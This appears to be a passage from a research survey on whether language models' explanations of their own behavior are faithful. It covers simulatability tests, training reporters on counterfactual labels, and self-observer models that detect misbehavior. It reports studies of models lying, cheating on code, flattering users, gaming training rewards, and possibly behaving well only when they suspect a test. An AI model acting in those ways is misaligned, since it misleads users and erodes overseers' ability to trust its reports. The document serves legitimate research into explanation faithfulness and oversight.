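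When people scored GPT-4 Turbo, precision was 81% to 89% for summaries and 51% to 59% for medical advice. Generality was about 0.5 for summaries and 0.2 for medical advice. Medical advice may be less predictable because it depends on small details. For example, if someone with chest pain during exercise adds that they have started taking a caffeine supplement, the sensible advice changes.

The method also worked less well on medical questions. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and only 52 of the 90 changed medical questions fit the explanation they were written for. The summary scores may make the explanations look better than they are, because there was no comparison without explanations, and any decent summary should include the key event.

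### Influential words and written reasons

Attribution methods produce explanations without asking the model to write them. They remove parts of the input and measure how much the output changes, which identifies the most influential words or sentences. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared these explanations with rationales written by the models themselves. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

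| Explanation | Gain over no explanation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluency didn't make explanations more useful for predicting the model's answers, and a quoted sentence from the passage was more useful than the model's justification of its answer. But a quoted sentence or a chain of reasoning can also improve predictions by helping the reader understand the passage. In one case, GPT-5 mini had predicted that a model would give a founding date for the Office of Eastern Medicine. The model's reasoning mainly supplied a fact about the passage, that it mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, and GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted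 that the model would give no answer.

### Readers who share the model's habits

A reader trained on much the same human text as a model may predict its outputs well without learning anything about how it works. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), where language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's professions from their biographies. The classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. Language models that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets, which required them to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

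Poché and colleagues found that telling readers to predict the model's answer instead of answering the question themselves, as the prompt in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) does, generally made predictions worse. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" stops readers from doing the task themselves, but it rewards explanations for revealing which label is which. A sham explanation that only named the predicted class beat every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a sham as a baseline and using more cases in which the model is wrong.

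Subtracting the score a reader gets without an explanation removes the effect of what the reader already knew, but not of what the explanation teaches about the task. Mills and colleagues note that a calculus lesson, for example, would help a weak reader predict the answers of any model that is good at calculus. They therefore used questions without an agreed answer and tested readers on scenarios with details that were missing from the examples.

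A more direct control is to swap in another model's explanation. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5 mini the reasoning of Llama 3 8B and had it predict the behavior of the other two models. The average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 when it read those models' own reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used explanations from a different family of models that had given the same answer, and found 88% to 95% of the NSG that the model's own explanations produced. In both experiments, around nine tenths of the benefit depended little on which model wrote the explanation.

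Researchers can also select cases where the model's behavior surprises the reader. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) does this when it uses prediction scores as a training signal.

### Correct predictions from a wrong account

Claude's false claim that it carries the 1 passes this test on every sum that Claude gets right. Claude's mistakes might distinguish carrying from its actual method, since forgetting to carry can only cause errors in sums that require carrying, while a bad estimate of the total could cause errors in other sums too. If the mistakes don't distinguish the two methods, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal state.

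Mills and colleagues reply that prediction is a necessary condition, since a completely faithful and complete explanation would let a reader predict the model. An explanation that doesn't help must lack something, so the test is better at rejecting explanations than at confirming them. But a faithful explanation can still fail the test if the reader can't use it. Chen and colleagues point out that a printout of the model's weights is perfectly faithful but useless to a person. A reader may also fill a gap in the explanation with a fact the model hasn't learned. If the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model hasn't learned that pigs are omnivores, its answer about pigs can contradict the reader's prediction without contradicting the explanation.

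Another response is to claim less. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats explanations as claims about behavior, not about internal computation. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked about a function called with the numbers 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of return values as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The explanation that the names caused the mistake is well supported, but it doesn't specify how they did so.

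The same researchers tested whether tools that read activations help with such predictions. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and judged whether a proposed edit to the prompt would greatly change the behavior. Giving the agent activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) or sparse autoencoders did not improve its predictions over the transcript alone. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behavior, but they stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. A description can therefore be right about what a model represents without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

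### When a model merely agrees with itself

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests comparing a model's outputs measure only self-consistency. A model might answer questions with one set of parameters and explain its answers with another. If it learned both skills from human text, its answers and explanations would often agree because people's usually do. A reader could then predict the model's answers correctly from an explanation that had no connection to the computation behind them.

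The swap experiment only partly addresses this objection. A model's own explanations had an NSG 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations from other models. The paper attributes this to *privileged access*, a model's advantage in explaining itself. But the other models came from different families and were trained differently, so the gap could also arise because a model's answers and explanations reflect the same training data. A stricter comparison would use an explainer trained on the same data as the model.

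Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It estimates these contributions by hiding random sets of words and recording how the output changes. If a remark about a professor's opinion strongly affects the answer but hardly affects the explanation, the score is low. They consider this a small step toward measuring faithfulness but still call it a measure of self-consistency, because the same words can influence an answer and an explanation for different reasons.

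Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single mismatch between an explanation and the model's behavior is weak evidence against the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated the size of this effect by running two models repeatedly. A reader who always knew the most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual explanations yielded about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

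## Training models on measured causes of their own behavior

Researchers can use counterfactual experiments to train explanations as well as to score them. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the hint "The answer is B", and a model answers B. Researchers can delete the hint, run the model again and record whether the answer changes, instead of asking a person whether the hint was the reason. They then train a reporter to predict the result. A reporter that describes how a sensible person would have approached the question predicts the wrong result whenever the model did something else, so simulating human judgment no longer fits the data as well as an accurate account does. This resembles the proposal to train on interpretability experts' answers about the network, but the answers come from experiments.

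### Three kinds of measured label

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues trained reporters on labels from three procedures and found that tens of thousands of examples were enough.

In the first procedure, the reporter describes features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder found in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The reporter receives one direction in place of a word and describes what kind of text activates it. The labels come from Neuronpedia, a public database where language models have summarized what the activating texts have in common. Li and colleagues also scored descriptions without these labels, by having a simulator model use each description to predict how strongly the direction would respond to each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

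The second is activation patching. While the predictor processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers replace its activation at one word, across a block of eight or nine layers, with an activation from "Rome is the capital of". They record whether the answer changes and, if so, what it changes to. The reporter has to predict both from the text, the position and the inserted activation.

The third is input ablation, which here means removing the hint from a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues worded the hint differently for each predictor so that it changed the answer about half the time.

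In the patching and hint experiments, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained to explain both themselves and each other. The table shows how often a reporter got the whole result exactly right.

| Predictor | Experiment | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patching | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
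| Qwen3 8B | Removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Removing the hint | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

Both reporters had the same labels, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference to privileged access. But when they withheld the inserted activation, Qwen still predicted 59.9% of its own patching results, more than Llama did with the activation, so most of Qwen's advantage can't come from reading that activation. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself to determine what Qwen would say without the hint, while Llama has to learn from examples which questions Qwen gets wrong. This gives Qwen an advantage that doesn't require any access to how the original answer was produced.

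The quality of feature descriptions seems to depend mainly on how closely the reporter's activations resemble the predictor's. A language model graded the descriptions against the labels on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

| Reporter for Llama 3.1 8B | Match with labels, held-out features | Simulator score, whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its close predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
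| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, converter not pretrained | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained converter | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The predecessor did as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama did worse, but it closed a good part of the gap after the researchers pretrained a linear map to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. So "self" is somewhat misleading, since any near relative has the same advantage. The advantage is useful because labels take a lot of resources to produce. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final match with the labels, and Qwen reached 35%.

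### Which model the explanation describes

Fine-tuning a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so labels based on the original model's behavior eventually become inaccurate. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, and is trained to explain that removing the hint changes its answer to B. If the model stops following the hint during training and answers B both times, it will probably still give the explanation it was taught, even though removing the hint no longer changes its answer.

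Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that it often gives the explanation that fits its new behavior instead. They trained Qwen3 8B to minimize

*L* = E[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + λ E[*D*_KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))],

where *e* is the labeled explanation for question *q*, *p*₀ gives the original model's probabilities and *p* the current model's. The first term teaches the explanations, and the second penalizes changes in the model's ordinary answers *y* to inputs *x*. Some drift remained. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation favored its new behavior 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral judgments of Reddit posts and 63% on refusals. The hint result also held in four other models of 4 to 32 billion parameters.

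To test whether the new behavior was easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model. This copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. The first model had also scored 78.5% on the original's behavior, so the new behavior was no easier to explain.

Training on a different model's explanations also worked. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on Llama's explanations for the hint questions, which agree with Qwen's on only 53% of examples, while keeping Qwen's answers close to the original model's. Qwen still described its own behavior better than Llama's, but its accuracy was 69%, lower than when it was trained on its own explanations.

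The researchers found some evidence of how this happens by swapping activations between pairs of prompts and measuring the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. Swaps that changed the answer tended to change the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty and 0.20 in the original model. The explanation thus seems to reuse the computation that produces the answer, as a direct translator should. The evidence is less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint, where the correlation appeared in only one of the two directions of swapping.

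### When coupling breaks

Without the penalty on behavior change, the result reversed, and the models described the original model better than themselves. Guo and colleagues varied the conditions on the hint task.

| Condition | Coupling appears | Coupling disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the penalty, λ | About 0.005 or more | Below that |
| Labels that agree with current behavior | 70% or more | 60% or less |
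| Rank (size) of the added weights, when training only those | 96 or more | 80 or less |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ or more | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The researchers hypothesize that the labels have to stay mostly true of the model as it changes. The experiment in the second row tests this most directly. At every step, they replaced the labels with new ones and controlled what share matched the model's current behavior. When that share was below 70%, explanations of both the old and the new behavior collapsed.

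That threshold is unlikely to be general, since Llama's labels agreed with the original Qwen's only 53% of the time. The relabeling experiment used five times the usual learning rate because even very noisy labels did little damage at the usual rate. The learning-rate results also count against the hypothesis, because the advantage of self-description grew at high rates, even though the model then drifts far from its labels, which should destroy coupling. Guo and colleagues report this as an open problem.

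The method also needs behavior that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request no matter who the user claims to be, nearly all the labels will be "would not change", and a reporter can learn to give that answer every time without learning anything about itself.

Within those limits, coupling extends to behavior that the explanation training did not cover. Guo and colleagues taught Qwen answers to nonsense science questions, such as which label a fictitious crystal gets under a fictitious scheme, but trained its explanations only on ordinary questions. Qwen then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8% of new ones. A version of Qwen that had never seen such questions did no better than chance at explaining this model.

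### The same two models, and no advantage

A hint tests only one planted cause and one possible effect. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE to label causes that nobody had planted. It is the system that traced Gemma's misreading of a function to the parameter names "max" and "min". CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of many real prompts, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out unexpected behavior. The investigator then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behavior recurs after each one. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

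After responding, the model is asked a yes-or-no question about each edit: would this change have made the behavior much more or less common? The label is "yes" if the edit moved the measured rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Edits that moved the rate by an amount in between are left out.

Training Qwen3 8B on about 37,000 of these questions also improved its answers about hints, which the training data did not target. Before training, it always answered that its verdict on a Reddit post would change if the user had not stated an opinion. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of those where it would not. Given the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted a change in 67% and 12% of these cases, respectively.

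Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and separately trained both on the same number of questions about Llama. Llama predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. All four trained versions matched Opus or came close. Li and colleagues had found a clear self-advantage for these same two models.

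### What could reconcile the results

Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. The effect may be fragile, since an earlier study of GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B by Binder and colleagues also found no self-advantage with hints. Alternatively, varied questions may need more data, because a reporter would first learn the predictor's general tendencies, which any model can learn, and only later pick up signals that the predictor alone has.

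The tasks also differ in how much a copy of the predictor can find out by acting as the predictor. In the hint task, it only has to answer the multiple-choice question. A CHIVE question is about how often a behavior would recur across many long responses to an edited prompt, and the copy can't produce those responses before answering yes or no. Sharing the predictor's weights should therefore help less on CHIVE questions, but this is a conjecture that nobody seems to have tested by varying response length while keeping everything else fixed.

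*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6 27B. In this role, the model answers questions about what it did or will do in its ordinary role. The training labels come from the model's own sampled responses. On five tests of detecting misbehavior such as lying and cheating on code, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647. The observer's largest gains were on sycophancy and on answers distorted by irrelevant information about values, both of which depend on what the model would have said otherwise.

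However, the comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the two trained outside models were weak baselines. A more capable outside model scored 0.828 without such training, just by reading the transcripts. The paper also leaves open whether the observer reports internal states or has only learned to model the assistant well, since all its training answers concern visible behavior.

Differences in training method don't explain the conflict by themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained added weights of rank 64 in Qwen, which was too low for coupling in Guo and colleagues' experiments, but the observer outperformed outsiders with rank 32. Coupling is also different from privileged access. A model's explanations can follow its own behavior when the labels don't, even if an outsider with enough data could do just as well. The "outsider" in Guo and colleagues' check was also a copy of the same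 original model.

### From detecting a cause to disclosing it

A model that can say whether a cue mattered when asked about it may still omit that cue when asked to explain itself. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tested this with inserted words in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model has to choose between "to be helpful" and "to take credit". If adding the word "secretly" switches the model's choice to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

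They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to predict whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between prediction and truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still seldom mentioned the influential words in their explanations. So they turned to reinforcement learning with the reward

*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, and 0 otherwise,

where *I* is 1 if the insertion changed the decision and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions it. The researchers evaluated the result with Phi-CCT, the correlation between *I* and *M* over a whole dataset. It rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions held out from training. Transfer between types of influence was weak. Training on random words helped Llama somewhat with phrases stating the user's opinion, but not the other way round, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

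Phi-CCT is hard to game by simple means. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which introduced it, proves that a model needs some information about which words matter to expect a score other than zero. But the reward differs from the score. If 90% of insertions had no effect, a model that never mentioned any would earn 90% of the possible reward while scoring zero on Phi-CCT.

The model can also earn reward by changing its decisions instead of its explanations, because *I* is measured on the current model at each training step. A model that learned to ignore every insertion and mention none would earn the full reward. Ignoring the insertions might be desirable, but the explanations would not reveal what had influenced the original model. The high correlations show that the models did not learn to ignore every insertion. Cheah and colleagues also looked for two other shortcuts,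 copying large parts of the prompt and shortening explanations to avoid risk, and concluded that the models did not use them.

### Explaining a classifier in words

OPeX uses reinforcement learning to train a separate reporter model. In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, Malladi and Srivastava trained an 8-billion-parameter reporter to explain other models' classifications, rewarding explanations from which a reader can work out the predictions. Recoverability, their score for how well explanations recover the predictions, was about 0.99 on examples the reporter had seen and about 0.85 on unseen inputs. OPeX did better than GPT-4o, human-written explanations and *MaNtLE* (2023), an earlier explainer that was also evaluated by using its explanations to make predictions. In user studies, people classified 15% more accurately with OPeX's explanations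 than with strong alternatives.

The 0.85 is more informative, because a list of the seen examples and their predictions would have perfect recoverability. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) faced a similar problem. It rewarded explanations that helped another model predict the output, and had to penalize those that gave the output away. Even without such leaks, OPeX's reward can't detect a wrong account of how the classifier works, because, like other prediction tests, it depends only on inputs and outputs.

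### Transfer between styles of explanation

If training teaches a model which parts of the input affect its decisions, and not just how to phrase one kind of answer, the improvement should carry over to other ways of asking. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this on three classification tasks. For each input *x* and predicted class *ŷ*, they replaced one word *w* at a time with a placeholder and computed its influence,

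*I*(*w*) = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *w*).

The label was the word with the largest influence on the prediction. Explanations came in three styles, in which the model had to name the word, blank it out, or replace it so that the prediction would change. An explanation counts as faithful if the corresponding edit changes the prediction. The table shows the share of faithful explanations when the 13-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 classifies the sentiment of tweets.

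| Style | Before training | After training | The labels themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% | 20.4% | 30.4% |
| Replace it | 30.3% | 59.5% | 43.5% |

Training in one style of explanation usually improved the others. For example, a model trained only to name words also got better at editing them. Training on the correct classifications alone did not have this effect. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, however, the model trained to name words got slightly worse at blanking them out and clearly worse at replacing them.

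### Errors in the labels

As the last column of that table shows, most of the labels failed the faithfulness test that Doi and colleagues used, often presumably because no single word decided the prediction. They therefore call the labels "pseudo-faithful".

Feature descriptions have a related problem, because the labels used to grade them can be vague or wrong. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible grade, and blamed the reporter alone for only about 27% of them. In about 43%, the label was vague or wrong. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than", but its label mentioned technical terms for computation. The trained reporter correctly described comparisons and contrasts, and got no credit. Random errors of this kind can average out, and the reporter's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the labels did (45.1 against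 43.3). But a language model wrote these labels after reading example texts, and if it consistently chooses the interpretation a person would find natural, the resulting errors won't average out and the reporter will learn to do the same.

Labels from patching or from deleting a hint don't depend on anyone's interpretation, but they show only what happens after one particular change. CHIVE's evaluation questions also leave out behavior without a coherent cause, such as a story whose heroine's name changes from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits to the prompt, so a reporter's score is weak evidence of how it would explain such behavior.

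### Causes that nobody measured

Developers mostly want to ask a model "Why did you do that?" without having to suggest the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to answer this open-ended question, using the written reports from the same CHIVE investigations. They do not treat the reports as ground truth, because a report can be compelling and still miss an important cause.

The results were much weaker. When asked why it had reached its verdict on a Reddit post, the trained Qwen3 8B cited the user's stated opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. Opus cited it every time. Most readers of such a transcript would assume the model was flattering the user, and both models gave that explanation almost regardless of what the experiment had found. A larger model, Qwen3.5 397B, which had investigated itself, did better, with 61% and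 31% respectively.

On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but made strong readers' predictions worse. The explanations were specific and confident about causes and edits, but often wrong. They also included experiments that nobody had run, because training had taught the models the form of a measured explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the edit doesn't need the model to predict its effect. The explanations that matter most concern cases where no clean edit is available, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. In those cases, a developer has to trust that accuracy on measured causes carries over to unmeasured ones, much as the SmartVault's owner had to trust a reporter trained on thefts that people could see.
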